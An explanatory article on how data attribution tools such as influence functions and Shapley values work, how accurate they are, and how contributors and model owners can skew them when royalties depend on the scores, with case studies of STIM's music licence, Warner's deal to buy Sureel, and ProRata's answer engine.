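# Attribution and interpretability tools when money or liability depends on their results

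## What the tools measure, and who can change the result

Attribution and interpretability tools are methods for explaining why an AI model behaves as it does. Developers train most modern models by having a program adjust millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules, so someone who wants to know why it wrote a particular sentence or turned down a particular loan applicant has to work it out afterwards. Researchers built the tools to help with this, mostly so they could debug models and clean up training data.

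People now use attribution and interpretability tools for more than debugging. Some music and answer-engine companies pay rights holders by measured contribution, lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, and some safety auditors examine a model's internals before its developer releases it. In these settings, someone gains from a different result, which was rarely true when researchers were looking for bugs.

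### Three families of tools

Data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a model's behaviour. Suppose an image generator produces a watercolour of a harbour. A data attribution tool scores every painting in the training set by its estimated contribution to that picture.

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to a single decision. For example, a lender's model might add 2 points for every $1,000 of income above the average, subtract 2 for every $1,000 below it, and subtract 5 for every missed payment. An applicant who earns $10,000 less than average and has missed three payments loses 35 points, 20 for income and 15 for missed payments. Those two numbers are the feature attribution. Anyone can calculate them directly for a model this simple, but for a neural network analysts have to estimate them, for instance by altering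 the inputs slightly and watching the output, or by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to that applicant's.

An interpretability finding is a claim about what a model represents or computes, based on its weights or its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs). A researcher might record a chatbot's activations as it processes a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, find a pattern that separates the two sets, and conclude that the model represents whether a statement is true. The researcher can test this conclusion by altering the pattern and seeing whether the chatbot's answers change.

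Data attribution has an agreed standard for a right answer, which the other families of tools mostly lack. It is therefore the best case for judging how far the numbers these tools produce can be trusted.

### Leaving one example out

The standard is the leave-one-out effect: the change in a model's behaviour when someone retrains it without one example or group. With a million training examples, measuring it directly takes a million extra training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. An influence function uses gradients to approximate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. For a model with trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the effect of removing example $z$ on the model's loss (its error) at a test example is roughly

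$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z$, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

The right-hand factor is the gradient of the loss on $z$. It has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes, so it shows which way $z$ pushed the model and how strongly. The left-hand factor is the gradient of the loss on the test example, so it shows which parameter changes matter for the behaviour in question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, removing $z$ makes the model worse at the test example.

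The inverse of the Hessian, $H$, sits between them. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Koh and Liang describe the inverse as the "resistance" of the other training points. Removing $z$ has little effect where the rest of the data tightly constrains a parameter, but it can have a large effect where nothing else does. The formula includes $1/n$ because removing one of $n$ examples reduces its weight from $1/n$ to zero.

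### The formula on four numbers

Suppose the training data are 2, 3, 4 and 11, and the "model" is their mean, 5. The mean is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$. The gradient for a point $x$ is $\theta-x$, which is −6 for the point 11. The Hessian, which here is just the second derivative, is 1. The behaviour of interest is the model's own value, whose gradient is also 1. The formula therefore gives $\tfrac14\times1\times1\times(-6)=-1.5$.

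| Point removed | Mean of the rest | True change | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 3 | 5.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 5.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 3 | −2 | −1.5 |

The formula underestimates the effect of each removal by a quarter. It extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in a point's weight, but when a point is actually removed, each remaining point counts for a third of the mean instead of a quarter. With a million points the gap would be negligible. Even with four, the proportions are right, so people dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the size of the effect would get the same shares from either column.

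The formula is less accurate for groups. Removing 4 and 11 together lowers the mean by 2.5, but the formula's two separate estimates add up to a drop of only 1.25. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard estimate for any group is the sum of its members' scores, which leaves out interactions between them. A record label or a newspaper contributes a group of examples, so this error directly affects payment.

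The example also shows why unusual points score high. The point 11 has the largest gradient because it lies furthest from the mean. In larger models, the examples that the model fits badly also tend to have large gradients, and Koh and Liang note that outliers can dominate the parameters for this reason. The formula does not distinguish a rare, valuable observation from a typing error. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that statisticians used influence functions early on to detect outliers, and that a contributor can exploit this sensitivity to outliers by making ordinary data look unusual.

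### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out scores also go wrong when two people supply the same information. Suppose Anna and Ben each contribute an article stating some fact, and the model answers a question correctly if it trained on either. Removing just one article doesn't change the answer, so both get a score of zero, even though the model would get it wrong if both were removed.

The Shapley value, from game theory, pays each participant their average added value over all orders in which participants could join. If Anna joins first she adds the whole answer and Ben adds nothing; in the other order it is the reverse. Each gets a half. In symbols, for a set $D$ of $n$ contributors,

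$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $S$ is any group that does not include contributor $i$, and $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on that group's data alone. The numerator is the change in performance when $i$'s data is added to the group's. The binomial coefficient counts the groups of the same size as $S$, and dividing by it gives every size equal weight.

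Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied the rule to training data and argued that it is fair. Data that never changes performance should earn nothing, data sources that always add the same amount should earn the same, and when performance is a sum of separate scores, each source's payment should be the sum of its payments for those scores. Leave-one-out scores also meet these conditions, but they fail a fourth, that the payments sum to the total gain. Anna's and Ben's scores sum to zero, although the answer was worth one. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions.

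Even so, it does not give data a fixed price, because the value depends on the rest of the data, the learning algorithm and the performance measure, as Ghorbani and Zou stress. When they scored 22 British health centres on their contribution to a model predicting colon cancer, Nottingham had a clearly negative score. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in the Nottingham data the patients with a diagnosis were not noticeably older than those without. If payments had directly followed the scores, Nottingham would have owed money, though a different prediction task could have made its score positive.

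The exact calculation needs a trained model for every subset of contributors, which means 1,024 models for ten contributors and more than a billion for thirty. In practice, people sample some of the orders or approximate the leave-one-out effect instead.

### How close the tools come to retraining

Researchers usually test a data attribution method with the linear datamodeling score, described in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026). They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and record each retrained model's output on a test example. They then use the attribution scores to predict how the outputs will rank, and compute the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means none.

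For years the results on neural networks were poor, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that. The influence formula assumes that the model is at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, and developers rarely train neural networks to such a point. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence scores on these networks as the trained model's response to giving an example more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. A contract that defined a work's contribution as what the model would lose without it would need a different measurement.

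In 2025, attribution became much more accurate for one class of problem. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fixed every source of randomness in training and then differentiated backwards through each training step to compute the exact derivative that older methods approximate. They tested it on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) with Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions correlated with retraining at 0.97, while the established methods did no better than guessing. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, repeated the comparison on GPT-2, a small and much older language model, using 400 retrained copies. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates the same calculation by dividing training into a few segments, scored 0.387. Two scalable influence-function methods,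 EK-FAC and TrackStar, scored 0.257 and 0.184.

Explaining each output this precisely takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the method becomes less accurate as the removed share grows towards 20%. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed to explain many outputs by measuring combinations of them in a single pass, though their largest language model had 92 million parameters. The calculation also requires going through the training run step by step, so an outsider who has only the finished model cannot use the most accurate method available without the cooperation of the party whose model is in question.

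Checks on bigger models are coarser. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text related to biosecurity, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens (word fragments) that MAGIC ranked as most influential. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random. The scores clearly picked out text that affected the model's performance on the test, but dividing a royalty correctly between two of that text's authors would require much finer accuracy, which this experiment did not test.

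Retraining hundreds of copies of a large model is impractical for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model takes in most of its data. Researchers instead build cases where they know the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that only the documents they had written could have taught them. With one document per fact, a popular method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With fifty documents per fact, it recovered fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Changing the loss function and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document fixed some of this, raising recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. But ordinary keyword matching did well throughout. The drop with many documents matters because the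 facts over which publishers would want to divide payment are the popular ones that many of them report.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with and without the sentences that carried a given fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For facts, the best figure was 35%. In models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names, and about a fifth were fragments without a finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such sentences may really have shaped the model, since a model can learn that Paris is a likely answer without learning why. But a scheme that paid by these scores could pay more for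 a dateline than for the article that states the fact, and the paper warns of "unfair compensation" and "unwarranted blame".

Randomness in training also complicates attribution. Two runs on identical data give different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples differ. Vary and colleagues compared the variation in outputs from this randomness with the variation from changing the training subset. The variation from randomness was 3.4 times as large for an image classifier, and 0.2 and 0.4 times as large for two language models. MAGIC avoids the problem by analysing one specific model with its randomness held fixed. This suits a dispute over a particular product better than a standing price for a catalogue, because the ranking of contributors could change with the next version of the model even if nobody had changed a file.

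### Who can change what

The errors discussed so far come from the method. Once the result has consequences, the people involved become a source of error too. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists six actors in a copyright dispute over a model, from the creator of the data to the model's user, and notes that one person or firm may fill several of these roles at once. Four roles are enough to describe schemes that rest on a measured result.

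| Role | For example | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | A photographer, a record label | The data: its content, its form, and the number of names it arrives under |
| Model owner | An AI company, a bank | The model: what it trains on, how, and who may inspect it |
| Whoever computes the scores | The model owner, a vendor, an auditor | The method, its settings, the test questions, and which results to report |
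| Whoever pays or judges | A licensee, a court, a regulator | The rule that turns a score into money or a verdict |

Contributors have the least access. Wang and colleagues assume that a dishonest contributor can't see other contributors' data or the model's internals, and can only make small changes to real data before submitting it. Splitting one dataset among several false names takes even less skill.

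The model owner has far more scope to change the result. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a party that both trains the model and computes the influence scores. That party cheats during training, by producing a model with almost the same accuracy but different scores. It then computes the scores honestly, so an outsider who checks only the calculation would find nothing wrong.

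The choice of method can change the result without any cheating. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted some entries from nine datasets and handled the gaps in twelve routine ways, such as inserting the average or dropping the incomplete rows. They then valued the data with four standard measures, including leave-one-out and Shapley estimates. Any two ways of handling the gaps produced significantly different rankings. In one comparison the agreement between rankings was 0.32, on a scale where 1 means identical order. The choice of attribution method is just as open. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods across several uses of language models and found that none was best at all of them. Because each choice is defensible, someone can try several combinations and report the most convenient one.

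### When people respond to the score

The accuracy figures for MAGIC, TRAK and the other tools come from tests on data that nobody had altered to score well. The linear datamodeling score is computed by removing examples at random, so it doesn't test how the tools perform when contributors deliberately change their data to earn more money.

If a scheme paid for the four numbers in the earlier example by how far each one moves the mean, the person holding 4 could submit 20 instead. The mean would rise to 9, and removing the new point would lower it to 5.33. That change of 3.67, the basis for payment, is eleven times the 0.33 produced by the original value of 4. A better approximation would not help, because 3.67 is already the exact leave-one-out effect. It correctly measures the point's effect on the model, but that effect no longer indicates useful data.

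One measure of the damage is informativeness, or how well a measured score tracks the true contribution. It is the slope of true on measured contribution, which is how much more a contributor really added, on average, for each extra unit of score. Suppose true contributions have variance 4 across contributors, and the tool adds independent error with variance 1. The slope is 4/(4+1), or 0.8. Once payments depend on the scores, some contributors inflate theirs a great deal, while others lack the skill or inclination to. If these differences have variance 5 and are unrelated to true contribution, the slope falls to 4/(4+1+5), or 0.4. The tool hasn't changed, and validating it on the old data would still give 0.8. The slope falls because contributors inflate their scores by different amounts, and it would have stayed at 0.8 if they had all inflated by the same amount.

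Whoever computes the scores can change the result without changing the data, by choosing which method's score to report. Suppose there are five methods, each correct on average, with errors that differ from case to case. Scores from a method chosen in advance will be correct on average, but a scorer who runs all five and reports the highest will be too high on average, even though each method would pass if tested separately.

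## Music licences and answer engines that pay by measured contribution

In September 2025 STIM, the society that collects royalties for Swedish songwriters and music publishers, began offering AI companies a licence to train on its members' music. STIM wants part of the money to be divided according to measured influence. When a licensed model generates a song, a data attribution tool estimates how much each training work influenced it, and the owners of those works share that part of the money in proportion. According to STIM's launch statement, carried in CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, AI companies must use "neutral, third-party attribution technology". Nine months after the launch, Warner Music Group, one of the three largest music companies, agreed to buy the startup that supplies this technology.

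STIM kept the trial small, with two startups and a limited repertoire. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users make covers and AI-generated songs. As STIM describes the terms, a licensee may copy recordings and compositions to train a model, its users may generate music, and the results may go to streaming services. Use in advertising campaigns, television, radio or film needs a separate agreement, as does each retraining of the model. The retraining rule suits attribution because the ranking of contributors can change from one version to the next.

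Members choose whether to take part. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, explains in *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* that participants register their works with Sureel, the attribution startup, and distribute them through Cora Music, STIM's subscription service. Registration forbids AI companies from training on a work until its owner opts in.

### How STIM divides the money

The licensee pays a fee that depends on the number of works, the size of its business and other factors, plus a share of the revenue from the model and the music it generates. STIM charges for output as well as training because, it argues, the music remains valuable after training, when the company can sell a service and the generated songs can earn more money on streaming platforms. STIM concludes that rightsholders should earn "in proportion to the contribution their works have made".

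STIM instead divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence, so a famous song and a forgotten B-side earn the same. STIM's explanation of the rule gives no reason, but there are practical ones. At the training stage there is no particular output to trace, so a proportional split would need an estimate of each work's effect on the whole model. Removing one pop song from thousands would barely change the model, and calculating Shapley values for thousands of works would cost far more than the licence is likely to earn. Equal shares are also easy to check, because a songwriter needs to know only the total and the number of works. But they reward owners for having many works, whether or not the model learned much from them.

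STIM plans to use attribution for output. Where attribution isn't reliable, STIM switches to "analogy-based distribution", which divides the money according to how the AI service used the works in its training data.

The choice between the two rules can greatly change what each owner is paid. Suppose the output money for one month is 10,000 kronor, and the service used 1,000 works equally in training. If the fallback also treats them equally, each work earns 10 kronor. Attribution might credit one song with 2% of the influence and pay it 200 kronor, while hundreds of others get almost nothing. That song's owner earns more if STIM accepts the month's scores as reliable, and most other owners earn less. In its explanation, STIM doesn't give an accuracy threshold or say who decides whether the scores are reliable. If it settled both before anyone saw the scores, owners would have less reason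 to argue about reliability when their real complaint was the payment.

STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and says that it can use it to distribute income if the method proves reliable. At first, licensees must submit monthly attribution analyses for STIM to evaluate. Testing the method before using it to distribute income is sensible, but a trial with small sums can't show how informative the scores will remain once larger payments depend on them.

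### What Sureel measures

Tamay Aykut, a former visiting assistant professor at Stanford, founded Sureel in 2022. Public descriptions of its method are short. Warner Music Group (2026) says Sureel creates "AI DNA" for every work by breaking the work into parts and tracing how AI models use them. *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* gives a little more detail from a Sureel patent. The software runs as part of the model's training and learns "static attribution vectors", lists of numbers that help determine each training example's percentage of influence on an output.

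According to an undated page for Sureel's image product, the software observes each artist's influence on the model during training, then analyses how the model processes each new prompt, and combines the two into a score. If the music version works the same way, the vectors hold what the software recorded during training, and the software then compares that record with a new song.

This is why an AI company has to build Sureel into training before it can use STIM's licence. It also means that the licence doesn't help artists collect money from the existing models of Suno and Udio, two popular music generators, which were trained without Sureel. (The German society GEMA has sued Suno instead.) But the requirement may not apply to all of Sureel's products. Sureel offered a "decoupled" form of its image product that needed only the model's input, intermediate output and final output, but it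 described the integrated form, which required all the training images, as the most precise. MAGIC involves a similar trade-off between accuracy and access to training.

STIM promised in its launch statement that attribution will make revenues "auditable in real time". An auditor could trace a payment from a percentage to a songwriter's bank account, but checking the percentage itself is much harder. Sureel's method is proprietary and the model belongs to the licensee, so a songwriter whose work gets 0.4% of the credit for a song can't recompute the figure. Only the licensee could check it by retraining the model without some of the music. The licensee might be a fairly neutral tester, since a company that owes a fixed share of its revenue pays the same total whoever receives it, but it would have to pay for the extra training runs.

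The percentages can also look more meaningful than they are. Any set of positive scores will add up to 100% if each is divided by the total. A 60–40 split between two songs could mean that both strongly shaped the output, or that the tool detected two faint traces and found nothing else, and paying by percentage would divide the money the same way in either case.

People also disagree about what the tool should measure. In *What does an attribution engine actually do?*, the music publisher Monica Corton distinguishes three quantities: mathematical similarity, which compares features such as rhythm, pitch and chords; causal influence, which is whether a training song shaped the output; and resemblance as a listener hears it. These measurements can give different results. A jazz trio and a pop singer may use the same chords at the same tempo and sound nothing alike, while an AI-generated vocal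 may remind everyone of a singer who never recorded a song like it. Corton thinks all three are necessary but says that nobody has settled how to weight them.

A generated song might draw on both a famous hit and a library track (background music that companies license cheaply). If the attribution provider combines only causal influence and resemblance, the weight it gives each could decide who gets most of the money.

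| Work | Causal influence | Resemblance | Share with equal weights | Share with 80% weight on causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library track | 60% | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Famous hit | 40% | 80% | 60% | 48% |

Either weighting is defensible. The owner of the hit would prefer the first, and could argue for it without disputing a single measurement.

People disagree about whether attribution can measure even a work's causal contribution. According to Billboard, as relayed by 陳 (2026) in *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤* on the Taiwanese site iThome, supporters hope that attribution will allow payment by use, while some researchers doubt that anyone can isolate one work's contribution when tens of millions of works train a model together. STIM's small repertoire makes the problem easier than it would be for a model trained on most recorded music.

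### Warner's agreement to buy Sureel

Corton argued that whoever runs an attribution engine should have no ties to AI platforms or rightsholders. In her view, AI platforms have never made attribution a priority and have disclosed little about their training data. On June 10, 2026, two days after her article appeared, Warner announced an agreement to buy Sureel. According to 陳, the companies did not disclose the price, and Sureel had long argued for independent third-party attribution.

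Warner owns both recordings and compositions, and its publishing arm alone, Warner Chappell, has more than a million copyrights. When Warner's songs and other people's songs share a fixed sum, each percentage point that Sureel gives to Warner comes from someone else. Warner would be both a contributor and the party that computes the scores.

Warner's interest in Sureel's scores goes beyond how any single pot of money is divided. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Warner licensed Suno and Udio after settling its lawsuits against both. In August, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music expects AI music deals to boost subscription streaming revenue*, chief executive Robert Kyncl said that agreements with Suno, Udio, Stability AI and KLAY should "contribute materially" to the growth of Warner's subscription streaming revenue from October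 2026. If Sureel scored Warner's catalogue as having an unusually large influence on AI music, Warner could use the scores to ask for more in the next negotiation. Warner also agreed in April 2026 to buy Revelator, which handles distribution and royalty accounting for independent labels. It could therefore end up measuring its smaller competitors' contributions and keeping some of their accounts.

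Warner said in the announcement that Sureel "will continue to operate as a standalone platform" for the wider music and AI industry, with Warner's resources and strategic support. Warner has good commercial reasons to keep Sureel independent. Other labels would have little reason to register their music with a service they suspected of cheating them, and an attribution service covering only Warner's songs would be worth much less. Warner's money could also pay for better measurement. But a standalone platform can still have an owner that appoints its managers and sets its budget. The announcement doesn't mention an independent board, outside audits or limits on what Warner can see of other companies' data.

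A biased score would also be difficult to spot, because errors affect large and small owners differently. Suppose the score for each song is typically wrong by 30%, at random. Someone with one song could easily lose 30% of the royalty. For a company with 10,000 songs of similar value, independent errors would mostly cancel out, and its total would typically be wrong by about 0.3%. A deliberate 3% bias towards that company's catalogue wouldn't cancel out, and on a $20 million share it would be worth $600,000. A songwriter whose payments already vary by 30% would never notice it, so complaints from individual songwriters would be a poor way to detect the bias. This example isn't evidence that Sureel favours Warner.

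STIM has some protection because its rules require licensees to use an attribution provider "such as Sureel", so it could approve a different one. Switching would be awkward in the middle of a model's life, because Sureel collects part of its data during training. It would be easier at the next version, when the licensee needs a new licence anyway. STIM could also ask a second provider to score a sample of the same outputs. Disagreement wouldn't show which provider was right, but STIM would have reason to investigate if the differences consistently favoured Warner's songs.

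It is unclear whether the purchase has closed. The June announcement is headlined "Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI", but its text refers only to an agreement to acquire. Kyncl and the acting finance chief don't mention Sureel in their statements on the quarterly results Warner published on August 5. Warner's website also carried the release in which Sureel and Symphonic Distribution announced a partnership on July 20. That suggests Warner and Sureel were already working closely, but a buyer can publicise a partner's news before a sale is complete.

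The Symphonic deal also illustrates the conflict. Symphonic distributes music for independent artists and labels, who can opt in to earn money when AI models use their work. Sureel promises to tie the payments to "measurable contribution". Once Warner owns Sureel, musicians who have chosen to stay outside the major labels will depend on a major label's subsidiary to measure their contribution.

### Other providers, and the musicians themselves

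Like Warner, Sony has an interest in the technology. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* describes research on attribution for models whose developers kept no record of influence during training. A method that works on finished models would help any rightsholder make a claim against an unlicensed generator. Sony AI belongs to the same group as Sony Music, so if Sony Music made such a claim using Sony AI's method, its evidence would come from a tool its own group had developed.

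SOCAN, the Canadian society for songwriters and music publishers, took another route in July 2026 by partnering with Musical AI, an attribution company. SOCAN Magazine reports that Musical AI's chief executive, Sean Power, had demonstrated the company's technology at a SOCAN information session in October 2024. The tool identified the songs that had most influenced a generated piece and gave each song's influence as a percentage. Power said this refuted the popular belief that attribution is impossible for AI-generated music. Showing that such percentages are right takes more than a demonstration, because they have to be compared with known answers.

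A society like SOCAN or STIM has less reason than a record company to favour one catalogue, because its members are on both sides whenever payments are divided. But it has a reason to want attribution to succeed, since attribution supports its case for charging AI companies for output. It may therefore judge fairly between two members' songs and still be too generous in judging whether the attribution scores are good enough to use.

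Even with accurate attribution scores, payment for a recording would go to whoever owns the rights, and many of the people who played on it own none. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, launched a campaign over this in October 2026. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) reports that the union wants musicians to be able to approve or reject AI uses of their performances, receive credit, and share in the money when labels license recordings to AI companies. The union planned to resume talks on November 3 with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records over the agreement that covers musicians' work on recordings. If attribution showed that a recording contributed 2% to a generated song, the split between the label, the singer and the drummer would still depend on their contracts.

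### Counting claims in an answer

ProRata, an American company founded by the entrepreneur Bill Gross, pays publishers by a simpler measure. It runs an AI answer engine, which answers questions in writing instead of listing links. ProRata gives half its revenue to the sources and splits that half according to each source's share of the claims in an answer.

Suppose an answer brings in 10 cents and contains ten claims, of which six come from a newspaper, three from a medical website and one from an encyclopedia. ProRata keeps 5 cents. The newspaper gets 3 cents, the medical website 1.5 and the encyclopedia 0.5.

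This is easier than measuring training influence because the operator of an answer engine knows exactly which passages the model received. The software searches a collection of documents, retrieves a few relevant passages, and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from them. A person can read both the passages and the answer, so a publisher who doubts that an article supports a claim can compare the two, which a songwriter can't do with an attribution vector.

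The operator can also measure a passage's leave-one-out effect by deleting it and asking the same question again, which takes seconds and needs no retraining. With eight passages, even an exact Shapley calculation needs only 256 answers, one for each combination of passages. The model may phrase the answer differently each time, so a careful tester would repeat each combination, but this would still take far less computation than retraining.

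ProRata's method is convenient, but it measures only part of what made an answer possible. It counts claims in retrieved passages, so it pays nothing to the people who wrote the huge amount of other text from which the language model learned to write and picked up its general knowledge. A matching passage also doesn't prove that the model needed it, since the model may have known the fact already. It is still reasonable to pay for support that a reader can see.

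Counting claims also leaves some difficult decisions to the operator. If five newspapers report the same election result, the search software may retrieve only one and the other four get nothing, so the search ranking determines who gets paid. The operator also has to decide what counts as one claim. "The minister resigned on Tuesday after a bribery investigation" could be one claim or three. And if every claim has equal weight, a newspaper that spent six months uncovering the bribery earns the same for that claim as another source earns for reporting the day of the resignation.

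Music generators could use a similar approach. A user might choose three licensed songs as a starting point for a new one. The company could record which songs the user chose and pay their owners each time, without estimating anything about training. It would still have to measure how much each song contributed, but it would be comparing three known songs instead of millions. As with ProRata, the songs used to train the model would need a separate payment, perhaps an equal one like STIM's.

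ProRata has its own conflict of interest, because it pays sources for their share of answers and also sells a product that helps customers become more visible in AI answers. If the product raises a customer's visibility in ProRata's own engine, that customer is paying ProRata for a larger share of the money it distributes, at the expense of publishers who didn't buy the product. If it works only on other companies' engines, the conflict is weaker, but ProRata would still be selling advice on how to influence the kind of selection its payments depend on. Publishers could reasonably ask ProRata to keep the two businesses separate and to show that buyers of the product don't gain share in its own answers.

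### Payments so far, and writing for the score

Little evidence shows how much money has been paid based on these measurements. When *Generating Music, Paying Musicians* appeared, the STIM licence was too new for any concrete examples of payments. It is unclear whether STIM has since paid anyone on the basis of attribution, or how much ProRata has paid its sources. Warner expects revenue from AI companies, but that isn't evidence of such payments, since a record company can license its catalogue for a negotiated fee without measuring any song's influence.

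If the payments become large, they may change what people write. *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* (2026) warns that people may write music to maximise their training royalties. Under STIM's equal shares, a composer could earn more training money by writing ten quick pieces than by spending the same time on one good piece. Under attribution, the composer would look for the kind of music that scores highly and write more of it. Neither strategy would break any rules. The pieces would be real works under the composer's own name, and the attribution scores might be accurate.

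Unlike streaming royalties, training royalties don't require anyone to play the song, so music that nobody wants to hear could still earn money if AI companies train on it. STIM's limited repertoire keeps this manageable for now, because a society can check a small catalogue and reject obvious filler. That would be much harder with the millions of musical works already in Sureel's registry.

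## Whether attribution is precise enough to set royalties

STIM intends to pay by attribution only if the method proves reliable, but it hasn't said how reliable the method must be. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose splitting each creator's pay between royalties and a fixed fee according to how well the tool measures that creator's contribution. The royalty share ranges from a large part of the pay for well-measured contributions to almost nothing for badly measured ones. After testing four current methods on two music generators, they recommended paying almost every creator mostly in fixed fees.

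### A contract that depends on precision

A creator here can be a songwriter, a band or a record label, and the contract covers a whole catalogue. Informativeness is still the slope of true on measured contribution, but Zhang and colleagues calculate it for each creator separately, from how the two figures vary over time or between generated songs. For creator $j$, with true contribution $a_j^*$ and measured contribution $\hat a_j$,

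$$\mathcal I_j=\frac{\text{covariance of }a_j^*\text{ and }\hat a_j}{\text{variance of }\hat a_j}$$

The numerator is larger the more closely the two figures move together, and the denominator is how much the measured figure moves at all. If the measurement equals the truth plus independent error, informativeness runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). The creator receives

$$w_j=f_j+\rho_j\,\hat a_j\,\pi$$

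where $f_j$ is the fixed fee, $\rho_j$ is the royalty rate and $\pi$ is the service's revenue. The product $\hat a_j\pi$ is the revenue that the tool attributes to the creator.

The model assumes that creators dislike unpredictable income. They value a contract at its average payment minus $\alpha_j/2$ times the variance of the payment, where $\alpha_j$ is the creator's risk aversion. A higher royalty rate ties pay more closely to true contribution, but it also exposes the creator to more variation, much of which may be measurement error. To balance the two, Zhang and colleagues choose the rate that maximises

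$$\rho_j\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a_j\pi,\,a_j^*\pi)-\frac{\alpha_j}{2}\,\rho_j^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat a_j\pi)$$

The benefit grows in proportion to the rate and the cost grows with its square. Setting the derivative to zero gives informativeness divided by risk aversion, which they limit to between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_j^*=\min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\mathcal I_j}{\alpha_j}\right)\right)$$

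Suppose Maja and Jonas each bring a service $5,000 of revenue in an average month. With revenue in thousands of dollars, the true figure has a variance of 1 for both, and the tool's error variance is 0.25 for Maja's catalogue and 9 for Jonas's. Both have a risk aversion of 2, and either would accept a guaranteed $3,000 a month.

| | Maja | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the measured figure | 1.25 | 10 |
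| Informativeness | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Royalty rate | 40% | 5% |
| Average royalty | $2,000 | $250 |
| Fixed fee | $1,200 | $2,775 |
| Average total | $3,200 | $3,025 |

The totals exceed $3,000 because the service has to compensate both creators for risk. If it gave Jonas the same 40% rate as Maja, it would have to pay him $1,600 a month for risk instead of $25, and nine tenths of the variation in his pay would come from measurement error.

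The formula is better for comparing creators than for setting the overall level of royalties. It gives the link between pay and contribution a weight of one, and a regulator who cared twice as much about that link would double both rates. The number for risk aversion also depends on whether one measures money in dollars or thousands of dollars. Constant errors also have no effect on informativeness. If the tool added $1,000 to Maja's figure every month, her informativeness would still be 0.8, and she would collect an extra $400 a month.

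### Why profit alone leads to a flat fee

Maja costs the service $3,200 a month under this contract, but she would be just as happy with a flat $3,000, so a service that cared only about profit would offer her the flat fee. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for every creator in their model, because any royalty adds risk that the service must compensate the creator for. This is true even with a perfect attribution tool, because Maja's true contribution would still vary from month to month and she would want compensation for that too.

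A royalty therefore needs some further justification. The formula for the royalty rate assumes one: that the service, an auditor or a regulator wants pay to depend on contribution for its own sake.

Another possible reason to pay royalties is to encourage effort. In an extension of the model, creators decide how hard to work after seeing the contract. For three illustrative creators, the best royalty rate for encouraging effort was about 98%, while the formula based on precision gave at most 38%. The case for fixed fees is therefore much weaker if royalties lead people to make better training music. But royalties can't improve recordings that already exist, and creators might work on raising their attribution scores instead of improving their music.

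Creators may also want their payments to grow if AI music becomes a much bigger business. A service could arrange this without attribution by promising each catalogue a fixed percentage of revenue. The contract that Zhang and colleagues analyse leaves out this option, although it would avoid attribution errors.

### Twenty-two artists, retrained one at a time

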